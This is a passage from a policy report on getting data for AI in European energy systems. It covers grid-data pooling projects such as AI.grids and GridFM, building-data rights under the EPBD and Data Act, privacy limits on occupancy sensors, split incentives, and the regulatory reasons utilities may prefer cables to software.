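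The most direct criticism of the data provisions came from BDEW, which represents more than 1,900 German energy and water companies. Its *EU Commission draft proposals on electricity network charges and smart grids* (2026), also a response to the leaked draft, objects that operators would face new costs for data interfaces, cybersecurity, liability and maintenance, and that the draft doesn't specify who would pay them. BDEW has an interest in lighter duties for its members, but the final text doesn't specify who would pay either.

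CEER (2026), the association of Europe's national energy regulators, supports the proposal's broad aims but concentrates on its members' powers, insisting that they continue to design network charges. The proposal mentions an opinion from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) but leaves the opinion's date blank, so legislators received the text without the EDPS's assessment of the privacy rules.

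### AI.grids

Some operators have started without waiting for the law. Forty-eight organisations signed an agreement in Brussels on 3 June 2026 to build open AI models for European electricity networks, in a project called AI.grids. According to Balkan Green Energy News (2026), the signatories are 12 transmission operators, six distribution operators, 21 research organisations, five companies, three industry associations and CRESYM, the non-profit research association coordinating the project.

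The project began as a plan that researchers presented at a workshop in Brussels the previous December. INESC TEC, a Portuguese research institute that helped write the plan, describes eight activities, starting with the choice of uses and algorithms. Developers would train the models on large amounts of synthetic data, build the infrastructure for sharing data, and only then train the models again on operators' real data. The last activity would be an evaluation with operators. This order lets developers begin while lawyers are still negotiating access, but they will learn little from early results about the value of pooling operators' data.

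Antonello Monti, a Fraunhofer researcher who proposed the project with two colleagues, says it will begin with two tasks. One is to represent a network and calculate how power flows through it, and the other is to forecast generation and demand. The project will combine its members' data with synthetic data based on information about Europe's infrastructure.

In *The AI.grids Initiative*, Fraunhofer Center Digital Energy says it leads a group that will define the smallest dataset sufficient for training, design common data systems and create synthetic data where operators can't share real data. Defining a minimum dataset is a good start because an operator's lawyers can assess a short list of measurements much faster than a general request for grid data.

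The partners have set aside EUR 2.5 million for the initial phase, an average of about EUR 52,000 each. That could pay for a prototype and some data preparation, but not for years of maintenance in control rooms. Monti expects the first operational software release in early 2027. The Slovenian operator ELES expects a first prototype within a year of the signing, followed by two years of evaluation. On either schedule, the first version will arrive before the framework in Article 18a exists, so the partners will have to rely on existing law and private agreements.

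The project's commitment to open-source development also conflicts with the need to keep grid data secret. Outsiders can check the quality of an open model, but a model trained on real transmission data might help an attacker find weak points in the grid. AI.grids could publish its code and a model trained on synthetic data, and share the model trained on real data only with grid operators.

Enlit reports that Horizon Europe will also provide about EUR 75 million for AI in energy in 2026–2027. One of its calls, the European Commission's *Data sharing to support the training and development of AI foundation models*, is for projects that try connectors, federated training and synthetic data. Applicants must show that they already have access to large datasets. This rule avoids funding projects that never get data, but it favours groups that have already solved the problem the call is meant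 to address.

### What GridFM learns

GridFM shares a model instead of operators' data. It began with *Foundation Models for the Electric Power Grid* (2024), a paper that called for such models. It is now an open-source project at the Linux Foundation's energy branch. The GridFM community has more than 380 members from over 120 organisations.

Its first subject is power flow, the calculation of how electricity divides among the lines of a network. Suppose a power plant at A sends 90 megawatts (MW) to a town at C. One line runs directly from A to C, and two more form a detour through B. If the three lines are identical, the detour is twice as long and carries half as much power, so the direct line carries 60 MW and the detour 30 MW.

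Real alternating-current networks need a more exact calculation. At each junction i, the power entering the grid has to satisfy

P_i = V_i × Σ_j V_j × [G_ij cos(θ_i − θ_j) + B_ij sin(θ_i − θ_j)]

Here V is the voltage at a junction, θ is the timing of its alternating wave, and G and B describe the electrical properties of the network between junctions i and j. A similar equation covers reactive power. A conventional solver starts with estimates of the unknown voltages and timings, calculates how far the equations are from balancing, and corrects the estimates until the error is negligible.

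Enlit's *Grid foundational models emerging* describes GridFM's work in two phases. The developers first collect many solved power flows for different networks and loads. They then hide some of the values in each one and train a model, GridFM-v0, to fill them in. Because the solver has already calculated the hidden values, nobody has to label the data by hand.

An operator can download the trained model and adapt it to its own network without sending any data out, as the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec plans to do. The US Department of Energy presentation *GridFM* (2025) also treats the model as a test case for federated learning among operators. GridFM can therefore avoid much of the negotiation that AI.grids faces, though each operator needs staff who can adapt a model.

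### Grid models against conventional solvers

The case for grid foundation models is their speed. Slides published by ESIG, an association of energy-system experts, set the goal of exploring billions of future scenarios on large networks while staying accurate when a network's layout changes. There is still little public evidence that a grid foundation model meets these goals on an operator's real network.

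CANOS, a more specialised model that Google DeepMind researchers described in 2024, provides better evidence. It is a neural network for optimal power flow, the task of choosing power plants' output to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading the grid. Its solutions came within 1% of the true lowest cost and took as little as 33–65 milliseconds, with promising results on networks of up to 10,000 junctions. The researchers used simulated cases on public test networks, so the model's speed did not depend on pooling operators' data.

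Suppose a planner has 10,000 scenarios to check and a conventional solver needs five seconds for each. The solver would take almost 14 hours, while a model that needs 50 milliseconds per scenario would take about eight minutes. If the planner then used the solver to recheck the 500 most worrying scenarios, the total would be about 50 minutes. Rechecking is safer than replacing the solver entirely, but a dangerous scenario that the model passed as safe would never be rechecked. An operator should therefore judge such a model by the dangerous cases it misses rather than by its average error.

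### How China and the United States assemble energy data

A draft of the EU's Roadmap, leaked in March 2026, presented data pooling partly as a way to compete in AI. In the draft's footnotes, the European Commission (2026) cited the US Genesis Mission and China's plan to combine AI and energy.

China needs fewer agreements between companies because one state-owned company, State Grid, supplies more than a billion people. Its managers can order regional branches to contribute data. In December 2024 the company presented Guangming, a large AI model for the power sector. In September 2025 the government set a target of having at least five specialised large models in use across the energy industry by 2027. Central control makes data easier to collect but doesn't make it accurate, and there is little independent evidence on how well the models work.

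In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order, directing the Department of Energy to build a platform that combines federal scientific datasets with the supercomputers of its national laboratories. Companies can contribute under agreements, but the order does not require utilities to share their operating records. The mission may therefore help research on materials or simulation sooner than it helps models that need fault records from local grids.

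American utilities have a separate project, the Open Power AI Consortium, which the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) launched in March 2025. EPRI, the chip company Nvidia and the AI company Articul8 worked on a language model trained on EPRI's technical library. An engineer could ask it about maintenance procedures, for example. EPRI already held the library, so the partners could begin without asking each utility for its network data. The model is useful for office and engineering work, but it can't learn from manuals how a particular grid behaves.

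The EU has the hardest task of the three, because it has more than 2,600 licensed distribution operators and no company or agency that can order them all to share data for AI training.

### Whether synthetic grids are enough

Developers may not need operators' data if a solver can generate unlimited training examples. Marc Gillioz (2025) presented one such approach to the GridFM working group. Because researchers have limited access to real network data, he and his colleagues used PanTaGruEl, a model of the European transmission grid. They estimated the loads, calculated which power plants would run, and produced realistic data series to train software that detects anomalies.

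Synthetic grids work well for teaching AI models the equations of power flow, because these are the same everywhere. Developers can also simulate dangerous situations on them that no operator would allow on a real network, and nobody has to reveal the location of a vulnerable substation.

Correct equations still give wrong answers if the network description is wrong. In the example with A, B and C, if the real direct line had half the impedance (opposition to alternating current) that the synthetic grid assumes, it would carry 72 MW instead of 60 MW. If its safe limit were 65 MW, a model that relied on the synthetic description would classify the line as safe when it was overloaded.

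An operator can correct this by giving the model data on its own lines, which doesn't require pooling. Other gaps are harder to fill because a solver can't calculate when an ageing cable joint will fail, how a sensor will drift or what an engineer will write in a repair log. Forecasting also needs real data on weather, consumption and customers' habits.

| Task | Is synthetic data enough? | What real data adds |
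|---|---|---|
| Calculating power flow | Mostly | The operator's own line properties and layout |
| Screening for congestion | Partly | Actual loads, and the limits that operators apply |
| Forecasting demand and generation | No | Past demand, weather and local behaviour |
| Predicting equipment failure | No | Fault and repair records from many operators |

Pooling is therefore most valuable for predicting failures, because failures are rare and equations cannot generate data on them. AI.grids is starting with power flow and forecasting, which are easier. But an operator can do much of the power flow work with synthetic data and much of the forecasting with its own data, so success in these areas would not prove that Europe needs a shared store of grid data.

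To test fairly whether pooling helps, researchers could train one model on synthetic data, another on one operator's records and a third on pooled records from ten operators. They would then compare the models on an eleventh operator's grid, using data that was not in any of the training sets. If the pooled model was no better, the cost and risk of sharing would be hard to justify.

### Whether voluntary pooling can work

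Eighteen operators joined AI.grids before there was a legal framework for it, which is some evidence that voluntary pooling can work. But signing an agreement is much easier than delivering ten years of fault records, and only six of those operators run distribution networks. The operators that join may also be the best organised, with modern equipment and clean data. A model trained on their records could perform worst for the small operators that most need help.

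The right to request the finished tools makes this problem worse. Suppose 20 operators could each prepare a dataset for EUR 200,000, and each dataset would improve the shared model enough to save every operator EUR 30,000. Each dataset would save the group EUR 600,000, three times its cost. But the operator that prepared it would spend EUR 200,000 to save EUR 30,000, and it could benefit from the others' data without contributing its own. If all 20 operators reasoned this way, none would contribute data.

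A grant of EUR 180,000 per dataset would change the decision, because the operator would then pay EUR 20,000 to gain EUR 30,000. Contributors might also get a model that works better on their own network, since it would have been trained on data from their equipment. The framework could also charge operators that use the tools without contributing, if the final law allows this.

The law could instead require grid operators to share their data. EESC's *Future-proofing electricity bills in the EU*, an opinion from the body that represents employers, workers and civil society in EU lawmaking, recommends requiring them to provide data for managing the grid in near real time. The recommendation concerns daily operation, but a similar duty could cover data for AI training. This would bring in reluctant operators and reduce the bias towards well-run ones. However, it would also encourage operators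 to send the least useful data that satisfies the rule, and it would mean sharing sensitive records from poorly protected companies.

Voluntary pooling will probably be enough to build prototypes with large operators, but it is unlikely to produce a representative collection of fault records from Europe's small operators unless someone pays them. A reasonable compromise would be to require operators to share a short dataset on equipment types, ages and failures, and to leave network layouts and live measurements to voluntary agreements. Developers could learn a lot about why transformers fail without knowing their exact locations.

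### Test facilities and regulatory sandboxes

Before a model trained on pooled data can influence a real grid, operators need somewhere to test it, such as a facility with simulated networks and laboratory equipment. The EU has funded one such facility for energy, and Horizon projects are expected to use it. A facility can, for instance, replay a past storm and compare the model's recommendations with what the engineers did. The next stage is a control-room trial, in which staff see the model's recommendations but still make decisions without them.

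A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement for a supervised trial, with a time limit and terms agreed in advance. Under the AI Act, developers in a sandbox may reuse personal data collected for another purpose to build certain systems in the public interest, including systems for sustainable energy and critical infrastructure. They may do so only if anonymised or synthetic data would not work, and they must keep the personal data in an isolated environment and delete it afterwards.

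Sandboxes can therefore help with the privacy rules and uncertainty about what the law requires, but they help less with liability. Authorities will not impose administrative fines under the AI Act on a participant that follows the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith, but the participant remains liable for damage to others. If a test caused a blackout, customers could still bring claims against the operator, so a careful operator would start on a part of the grid where engineers can quickly reverse the model's actions.

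## Getting access to data inside buildings

A company that wants to use AI to control heating in other people's buildings starts with no data, whereas a grid operator can train a model on its own data even if it cannot get its neighbours'. The company has to negotiate access building by building. The EU has tens of millions of building owners, and the data on a single office block is often split among several parties.

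The control systems are also hard to connect. Standards such as BACnet let equipment from different manufacturers exchange values, but installers name the sensors however they like. One may label the temperature of incoming air "AHU3_SAT" and another "ZUL_T_03". Before a model can use the readings, someone has to work out what each label means and which rooms it concerns. Suppose a building has 2,000 data points, and an engineer who costs EUR 80 an hour needs three minutes for each. The work takes 100 hours and costs EUR 8,000. If using the model saves EUR 12,000 a year, the owner recovers this in eight months, but if it saves EUR 2,000 a year, recovery takes four years.

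Many smaller buildings collect little data. They may have only one thermostat and no record of past temperatures. A modern heat pump measures far more, but it often sends the readings to its manufacturer's servers and shows the owner only a few of them in an app.

*Elaboration of legal studies on EPBD provisions* (Beamud, Baù and colleagues, 2025), a study of European building law, describes how architects, auditors and engineers repeatedly collect the same facts about a building, which raises costs and introduces errors. It attributes part of the problem to uncertainty about who owns the data and who is liable for mistakes in it.

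### Who may see a building's data

Article 16 of the EU's 2024 Energy Performance of Buildings Directive requires member states to give owners, tenants and managers direct access to "their building systems' data". This includes readily available data from automation systems, meters, control devices and car chargers. "Readily available" means that nobody has to install a sensor to answer a request.

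| Who wants the data | Condition | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, tenant or manager | It is data on their own building systems | No additional cost |
| A company they choose, such as a seller of AI controls | Their consent | No additional cost to the owner, tenant or manager |
| Other eligible parties, such as banks, aggregators and statistics offices | National rules | Each country sets the charges |

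Regulated companies that provide data services may charge only reasonable and justified fees. Engage4ESG's *European Commission Adopts Support Package for the Implementation of the Recast EPBD* explains that the Commission's guidance defines eligible parties as organisations with a legitimate interest in the data. A bank, for example, has a legitimate interest in data on the buildings it has lent money on. This access is mostly to the national databases of energy certificates, which help with planning renovations but contain nothing a model could use to adjust the heating every 15 minutes.

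Two parts of Article 16 could cause disputes. The word "their" is unclear in a rented building with a central boiler, because the landlord owns the boiler but its readings also describe the tenants' rooms. Third-party access is "subject to the existing applicable rules and agreements", so a controls company might argue that its service contract with the owner limits what others may see.

Detailed rules could have settled such questions. The directive required the European Commission to adopt implementing acts on interoperability and access procedures by 31 December 2025. The Commission's overview of the law and related documents, *Energy Performance of Buildings Directive*, still mentioned no such act in spring 2026, so the Commission appears to have missed the deadline.

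Member states are late too. They had to notify the Commission of their national laws by 29 May 2026, and on 15 July it opened infringement procedures against all 27 for not doing so fully, according to the EU Construction Platform's *Commission urges EU countries to implement reinforced building energy rules* (2026). A directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a country writes it into national law, so an owner whose controls company refuses to hand over data may have no claim under Article 16 before then.

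### Buildings that must have automation

A right to data is of little use if a building doesn't record any, so the directive also requires larger non-residential buildings to have automation and control systems where technically and economically feasible. The deadline was 31 December 2024 for buildings whose heating or air conditioning has a rated output above 290 kW, and it is 31 December 2029 for those above 70 kW. At 60 watts of heating capacity per square metre, these limits correspond to floor areas of about 4,800 and 1,200 square metres.

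The system has to log energy use continuously, detect losses of efficiency and alert the building's manager to them. It must also work with equipment from different manufacturers. The logs may be the most useful part for AI, although an owner who installs a system in 2029 will not have a full year of them until 2030.

The requirements for homes are lighter. From 29 May 2026, new homes and those undergoing major renovation should have electronic monitoring, effective controls and the capacity for demand-side flexibility. Countries may exempt renovated single-family houses if the costs exceed the benefits. eu.bac, the trade association of European controls manufacturers, acknowledges that the flexibility function may go unused in a building without a smart meter or a variable tariff.

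The directive is weakest on enforcement. It exempts buildings that meet the automation requirements from routine heating and cooling inspections, so an owner who wrongly reports compliance may also avoid the inspection that would reveal it. A European checklist published in 2026, iTeh Standards' *Checklist of compliance of building automation with EPBD requirements*, combines owners' declarations with supporting records and worksheets for inspectors. eu.bac wants authorities to check a random sample of buildings and penalise owners who miss the deadlines. Its members would sell more equipment as a result, but random checks are still the cheapest way to find out how many buildings comply.

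### What the Data Act covers

The Data Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies without the need for national laws. The *Factsheet Data Act* from the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, explains that users have had a legal right to data from connected products since 12 September 2025. A user is anyone who owns the product or has a contractual right to use it. A landlord who owns a heat pump is a user, and a tenant whose lease includes it may be one too.

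The right covers data that the product records through use and the information needed to interpret it. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) points out that it excludes derived or inferred data, such as results that a company produced by investing in its own analysis. The table shows how this distinction applies to three devices.

| Device | Data the user can obtain | Data the manufacturer can keep |
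|---|---|---|
| Heat pump | Water temperatures, power use, error codes | A prediction of when the compressor will fail |
| Thermostat | Room temperature, chosen setting, time of each change | A profile of the household's habits |
| Car charger | Start and end times, energy delivered | A forecast of when the driver will next plug in |

This division suits AI developers fairly well, since they want the measurements and would rather build their own predictions.

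If the user cannot read the data directly, the company holding it must provide it free of charge and without undue delay. Slaughter and May's *Digital Regulation Essentials* adds that the data must be of the same quality as the company's own. A manufacturer that receives a reading every minute therefore can't give the user only a monthly average. Where relevant and technically feasible, the company must provide the data continuously and in real time.

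The user can also tell the manufacturer to send the data to another company. The manufacturer may charge that company reasonable compensation, but a small business pays no more than the cost of making the data available. The recipient must not use the data to develop a competing product, so an aggregator could train a scheduling model on heat-pump readings but not use them to design a heat pump. Users cannot use the Act to send data to the largest technology platforms, which EU law calls gatekeepers. In exceptional cases, manufacturers may refuse access if they can show that disclosing a trade secret would probably cause them serious economic damage.

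According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Data Act September 2026 Deadline* (2026), manufacturers have also had to design new products since 12 September 2026 so that users can access the data easily, free of charge and by default. Access must also be direct where relevant and technically feasible. Products already on the market are exempt from this design rule. If owners replace 5% of their heat pumps each year, only about a quarter of heat pumps will have built-in access by late 2031, and the other owners will still have to request their data.

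The Act also grants a right to read data but not to send commands, which is a serious gap for AI control. A company can learn that a heat pump is running at 45°C and calculate that 40°C would be enough, but it still needs the manufacturer's cooperation to change the setting. In its Roadmap, the European Commission has acknowledged that the Act also does not fully fit regulated energy companies and their data.

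### How manufacturers have responded

Some heating manufacturers have published procedures for data access. Viessmann Climate Solutions' *EU Data Regulation 2023/2854* lists heating and ventilation systems, batteries, solar inverters, car chargers, thermostats and room sensors among the products covered. The company offers access through a standard software interface that users can connect to other systems. In *EU Data Act*, the Austrian heat-pump maker iDM says that users can retrieve their data or have it sent to a company they name.

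These are the companies' own descriptions, so they are weak evidence that an owner who asks will get complete data quickly. In the car industry, the data company CARUSO assessed whether more than 25 vehicle manufacturers made available the data needed for 12 specific uses, according to FIGIEFA's *One year of the Data Act* (2026), the notice for an October event. Someone could do the same for buildings by requesting a year of readings from 20 heat-pump brands and recording the delay, the interval between readings and the missing values.

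The terms of access are also unsettled. A Commission expert group has published model contracts, but they are not binding. Greenberg Traurig's *Action Required for Manufacturers of Connected Devices* warns manufacturers that the contracts favour users and in many places go beyond what the Act requires. The firm advises manufacturers, so its caution is unsurprising, but its warning still suggests that many will write their own terms. If they do, an AI company would have to read a different contract for each brand.

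National enforcement started slowly. Germany's law for enforcing the Act was still a bill in January 2026, four months after users gained their rights, according to *Data Act* (2026), a statement by the German consumer federation vzbv. Meanwhile, EU legislators are considering changes to the Act through the Digital Omnibus.

### Reporting rules in American cities

Many American cities have avoided the question of who owns the data by making building owners report their buildings' energy use every year. The cities then publish the figures for each building.

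| City | Buildings covered | What the owner must do | Further consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Over 25,000 square feet (2,300 m²) | Report energy and water use | Emission limits since 2024, with a penalty of USD 268 per excess tonne |
| Chicago | 50,000 square feet or more | Report energy use, with a professional check every three years | The owner must display the building's rating |
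| Boston | 20,000 square feet or more, or at least 15 homes | Report energy and water use, with periodic outside checks | Emission limits since 2025 for the largest buildings |

An owner whose tenants have their own electricity accounts cannot see the building's total use. California solved this with a law that requires utilities to give the owner one combined figure on request. Utilities don't need the tenants' permission if the building has at least three accounts, or at least five if any are residential. Published statistics use the same aggregation technique to protect households' privacy.

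The reporting rules seem to save some energy even though they only require disclosure. Karen Palmer and Margaret Walls of Resources for the Future compared office buildings in four cities that adopted the rules early with similar buildings elsewhere, and found that spending on energy fell by about 3%. Meng, Hsu and Han (2017), in *Estimating energy savings from benchmarking policies in New York City*, found larger reductions, of 6% after three years and 14% after four. The 14% figure may include the effect of other measures, such as the compulsory energy audits New York introduced in those years.

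American rules provide annual energy totals for many buildings, while European rules aim to provide more detailed data on each one. A company can use annual totals to find the most wasteful buildings in a city and offer their owners better controls. European certificates are often too inconsistent for this. But one number a year is almost useless for training an AI controller. New York's emission limits probably do more for AI control than its published data, because they give owners a financial reason to let a controls company into their buildings.

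### What field trials have found

Most field trials use either model predictive control or reinforcement learning. In model predictive control, software simulates how the building will respond over the next several hours, picks the cheapest plan that keeps people comfortable, carries out the first step and then plans again. In reinforcement learning, the software learns from experience which actions save energy without making rooms too hot or cold.

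In *Lessons Learned from Field Demonstrations of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning for Residential and Commercial HVAC* (2025), Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed 104 papers on trials in real buildings. They judged that 71% had designs that could make the reported savings unreliable. Among the rest, cost savings averaged 13% in commercial buildings and 16% in homes, with longer trials given more weight.

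Test design matters because the weather changes. If researchers run a new controller in a mild March and compare it with the old one in a cold February, the new one will seem to save energy even if it saves none. Switching between the two controllers every day or two gives a fairer comparison, since both run in similar weather.

Individual trials show how much the results vary.

| Trial | Building | Compared with | Length | Result |
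|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sturzenegger and colleagues (2016) | Occupied Swiss office | Earlier controls, in simulation | 7 months | Better energy use and comfort |
| Chen, Cai and Bergés (2019) | One conference room | Existing controller | 3 weeks | 16.7% less cooling |
| Zhang and colleagues (2019) | Office with radiant heating | Earlier fixed rules | 78 days | 16.7% less heating |
| Blum and colleagues (2022) | Office | Existing controls | 2 months | About 40% less energy for heating and cooling |

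The 40% saving in the last trial depended as much on the old controls as on the new ones, because a badly adjusted building is easy to improve. Larger sites tend to show smaller savings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), from Google and DeepMind, reported savings of about 9% and 13% at two facilities.

Comfort was maintained in the trials that reported on it clearly. The Swiss software kept an occupied office at a good comfort level for seven months, and the conference-room controller kept the room closer to the chosen temperature than the old one had. But most measures of comfort rely on temperature, and people may feel cold at a temperature that counts as acceptable.

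Savings in homes are more doubtful. In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (2022), Brandon and colleagues installed smart thermostats in randomly chosen Californian homes and followed energy use for 18 months. They found little evidence of savings, largely because residents overrode the automatic settings. This conflicts with the 16% average in the review, although the thermostats were simpler than most of the controllers it covered. Because the trial was randomised, it is stronger evidence than the review about what ordinary households will do.

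### How far data access limited the spread

Field trials cannot show directly how many buildings lack usable data, because researchers choose buildings where they already have access. Blum and colleagues list a lack of good data, scarce expertise and the industry's aversion to risk among the reasons companies rarely use predictive control. Sturzenegger and colleagues concluded that energy savings alone would probably not justify the initial investment in similar buildings. Only 13 of the 104 papers that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed reported costs or discussed the difficulties behind them, so the share of a typical budget spent on obtaining and cleaning data is unknown.

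The best evidence that inconsistent data is a barrier comes from Brick, an attempt to remove it with a common vocabulary for describing a building's sensors and how they relate to one another. In 2016, its developers used Brick to describe 17,700 data points in six buildings on different campuses, then ran eight energy-saving programs on these buildings without rewriting the programs. Someone still had to translate the old labels, but only once per building instead of once per program.

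Legal access therefore solves the smaller part of the problem. An owner who obtains 2,000 unlabelled readings under the Data Act still has to pay the engineer from the earlier example. The missing implementing acts on interoperability could do more for AI in buildings than the right of access, if they require common descriptions as well as common file formats.

### Sensors that show who is present

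Heating an empty room wastes energy, so controllers work better if they have data on where people are. An EU directive encourages the use of sensors that can provide it. By the end of 2027, non-residential buildings with heating or air-conditioning systems above 290 kW must, where feasible, have automatic lighting that can detect occupancy. The threshold falls to 70 kW two years later. The directive also requires air-quality monitoring equipment in many new and renovated non-residential buildings. eu.bac recommends that the monitoring include carbon dioxide, which can indicate occupancy because people exhale it.

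Even a carbon dioxide sensor can be used to estimate how many people are in a room. In *Indoor occupancy estimation from carbon dioxide concentration* (2016), Jiang and colleagues estimated the number of people in an office with about 35 seats to within four people 94% of the time. That is accurate enough to adjust ventilation but not to track individuals. In a one-person office, however, the same sensor shows when the occupant arrives and leaves.

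Workers have objected to sensors that monitor individual desks. In January 2016, journalists at the *Daily Telegraph* in London found boxes under their desks that detected heat and movement. Managers said the devices would help the company use less energy, but they had not asked staff first, and they removed the devices within a day after staff and the journalists' union complained.

Consent is a poor legal basis here, since employees can rarely refuse their employer freely, and European data protection authorities advise against relying on it. An employer usually needs a legitimate interest instead and must show that a less intrusive sensor would not be enough. In Germany, works councils also have a say over equipment that can monitor employees' behaviour.

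Rented homes have a similar problem. If a landlord owns the smart thermostats, the Data Act may treat the landlord as the user, even though the readings show when the tenant sleeps or goes away. The Act lets a user obtain personal data about someone else only if the GDPR provides a lawful basis. A landlord could probably justify checking for a broken boiler, but not reading a tenant's hourly temperatures to find out whether someone else has moved in. Britain's privacy regulator published its own guidance on smart devices in August 2026 (Hodge, 2026, *Data regulator issues privacy guidance over smart devices*).

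Designers can avoid much of the privacy risk by collecting less data. Ventilation for an area with 40 desks depends on how many people are there, so a system can count the occupied desks locally, send one total every 15 minutes and never store which desks were in use. Training a model requires a longer history, but area totals are usually enough for that too.

### When the owner pays and the tenant saves

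Even with good data and willing occupants, the person who must buy the controls may gain nothing from them. Suppose the controls cost EUR 50,000 and save EUR 12,000 a year. An owner who occupies the building recovers the cost in about 4.2 years. If tenants pay the energy bills, they get the savings and the owner gets no return, a problem economists call a split incentive.

| Arrangement | Owner receives per year | Tenants gain per year | Owner's payback |
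|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants pay the bills | EUR 0 | EUR 12,000 | Never |
| Grant for half the cost | EUR 0 | EUR 12,000 | Never |
| Lease passes on 80% of expected savings | EUR 9,600 | EUR 2,400 | 5.2 years |
| The same lease, with a grant for half the cost | EUR 9,600 | EUR 2,400 | 2.6 years |
| Fixed rent that includes energy | EUR 12,000 | EUR 0 | 4.2 years |

A partial grant therefore doesn't help on its own, because half of EUR 50,000 is still too much to pay for nothing.

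The lease in the table follows a clause that New York City developed in 2011. The owner recovers the cost of the controls from tenants, but each year's charge cannot exceed 80% of the savings an engineer predicted. Tenants gain if the controls save more than the yearly charge of EUR 9,600. If the controls save only EUR 6,000, tenants lose EUR 3,600 a year. Savings fell short often enough in the trials above to make this a real concern. The evidence for such clauses comes mostly from individual buildings whose owners volunteered.

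Including energy in the rent gives the owner the whole saving but removes the tenants' reason to be careful with energy. In *Utilities Included* (2020), Jessoe, Papineau and Rapson studied large commercial tenants and found that those who paid for their own electricity used up to 14% less in response to summer temperatures. Tenants whose rent includes energy would offset part of what the controls save by opening windows and setting thermostats lower.

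The owner might also earn the money back through higher rents. *Doing Well by Doing Good?* (Eichholtz, Kok and Quigley, 2010) found that American offices with a green rating charged about 3% more rent per square foot than comparable ones. On annual rent of EUR 400,000, that would be EUR 12,000, as much as the controls save. But a rating reflects the whole building, so controls alone would probably raise the rent by less.

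Since 2023, Germany has made landlords pay a share of the carbon price on heating fuel, from 0% for the most efficient homes to 95% for the least efficient. Through the Energy Performance of Buildings Directive, the EU asks countries to design renovation incentives that benefit both owners and tenants. It also suggests energy performance contracts, in which an outside company pays for the work and recovers its money from the savings.

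All of these remedies depend on shared data, because someone has to measure the savings. An owner needs the tenants' readings to prove that the bills fell. France addresses this by requiring landlords and tenants of offices and shops larger than 2,000 square metres to exchange information on energy use as part of the lease.

The split incentive is real, but it may explain less than its prominence suggests. *Split Incentives in Residential Energy Consumption* (Gillingham, Harding and Rapson, 2012) found that owner-occupied homes in California were 20% more likely than rented ones to have attic or ceiling insulation, but estimated that correcting the problem would save little energy overall. Building size may matter more for AI controls. At the 13% average saving from the reliable commercial trials, a building needs an annual heating and cooling bill of about EUR 92,000 to save EUR 12,000 a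 year. With a bill of EUR 30,000, the same EUR 50,000 system would save EUR 3,900 a year and take almost 13 years to pay for itself, even if the owner kept all the savings.

The automation requirement avoids the split incentive by obliging owners to install automation, but it applies only where automation is economically feasible. A landlord who would get no return on the investment could argue that it is not feasible. Countries can close this loophole by assessing feasibility on the savings for the whole building, whoever receives them.

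## Paying for data systems and AI

A landlord has little reason to buy better controls if the tenants would keep the savings. A network company may also have little reason to buy software, because many regulators let it earn more by building a new line. Governments that want to speed up the adoption of AI therefore need to know whether energy companies lack money or spend it on other things. A grant can make up for a lack of money, but a company that earns more from new lines may still build them instead of buying software.

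### Whether money is short

According to the IEA, 2.3% of energy start-ups sell AI-based products or services, compared with 4.3% in agriculture and 7% in the life sciences. About 1% of energy patents mention AI as part of the invention, and the share is similar for fossil fuels and clean energy.

These figures count companies and patents, so they could be misleading if a few companies raised very large sums. The patent data also stop at 2022, and developers often keep software secret instead of patenting it. There may be few start-ups because they can't find customers, even if investors are willing to fund them. Venture funds, which buy stakes in young companies, have reason to be wary of energy. Gaddy, Sivaram and colleagues (2017), in *Venture Capital and Cleantech*, found that these funds put more than USD 25 billion into clean-energy start-ups between 2006 and 2011 and lost over half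 of it. Software companies did better than those developing new materials or fuels, so these losses are a weak reason not to fund AI.

Network companies have far more to spend. Digital technology made up about 19% of the world's grid investment in 2023, according to the IEA's tracking of smart grids. In 2022 the European Commission expected the EU to invest EUR 584 billion in electricity grids between 2020 and 2030, including EUR 170 billion for digitalisation, or about EUR 17 billion a year. Much of this money pays for meters, sensors and control systems. Many AI projects are cheap by comparison. In the invented example of fault prediction, the operator needed only EUR 40,000 to correct its records.

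Low returns could also explain why companies hold back. Energy companies told S&P Global that 43% of the AI projects they had begun in the previous year were on track to pay back within 12 months of launch, and 63% of respondents said most projects would take longer. Yet few said that projects had fallen short of their goals, and 40% said that results had exceeded expectations for efficiency and productivity. These are the companies' own judgements, and productivity gains are hard to prove. But 12 months is also a strict standard for payback, given that a cable takes decades to pay for itself.

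The same companies expected the share with fully integrated pattern recognition to rise from 23% to 41% within a year. Companies without money would be unlikely to plan such a rapid expansion. For large utilities and network companies, the problem is therefore more likely to be how they allocate money than a lack of it. A small distribution operator or the owner of a modest office block, however, may be unable to pay.

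### Why a cable can earn more than software

A regulator typically sets a network company's yearly income with a formula such as

R = O + D + r × B

O is operating expenditure, the running costs such as staff and software subscriptions. B is the regulated asset base, the value of lines, transformers and other lasting assets that customers have not yet paid off. D is depreciation, the part of B that customers pay off this year, and r is the allowed return, which pays lenders and shareholders. The company recovers its operating expenditure without a profit, but it adds its capital expenditure to the asset base and earns a return on it for decades.

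*Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (Averch and Johnson, 1962) showed how this can distort a company's choices. If the allowed return r is higher than the company's true cost of capital c, the company makes an extra profit of (r − c) × B every year, so it can raise its profit by adding assets even when a cheaper method would do the same job. The extra profit disappears if r equals c, but regulators can only estimate c, and they often set r slightly high because they fear companies will otherwise stop investing.

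Suppose a distribution operator with an overloaded district can either reinforce the network for EUR 10 million or spend EUR 3 million on software that shifts demand away from the busiest hours. The figures below ignore discounting, which would give less weight to money in later years.

The reinforcement's value in the asset base falls evenly from EUR 10 million to zero over 40 years, averaging about EUR 5 million. A return 2 percentage points above the cost of capital gives the company an extra EUR 100,000 a year on average, or about EUR 4 million in total. Customers repay the software at cost, so the company makes no profit on it. Choosing the software would save customers EUR 11 million, but the company would give up EUR 4 million in profit.

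The example understates the software's cost if EUR 3 million doesn't cover the full 40 years. If the operator had to replace the software every ten years, four purchases would cost EUR 12 million, more than the reinforcement. Buying it once could still make sense, because the operator would have ten years to see whether demand grows as forecast before building anything.

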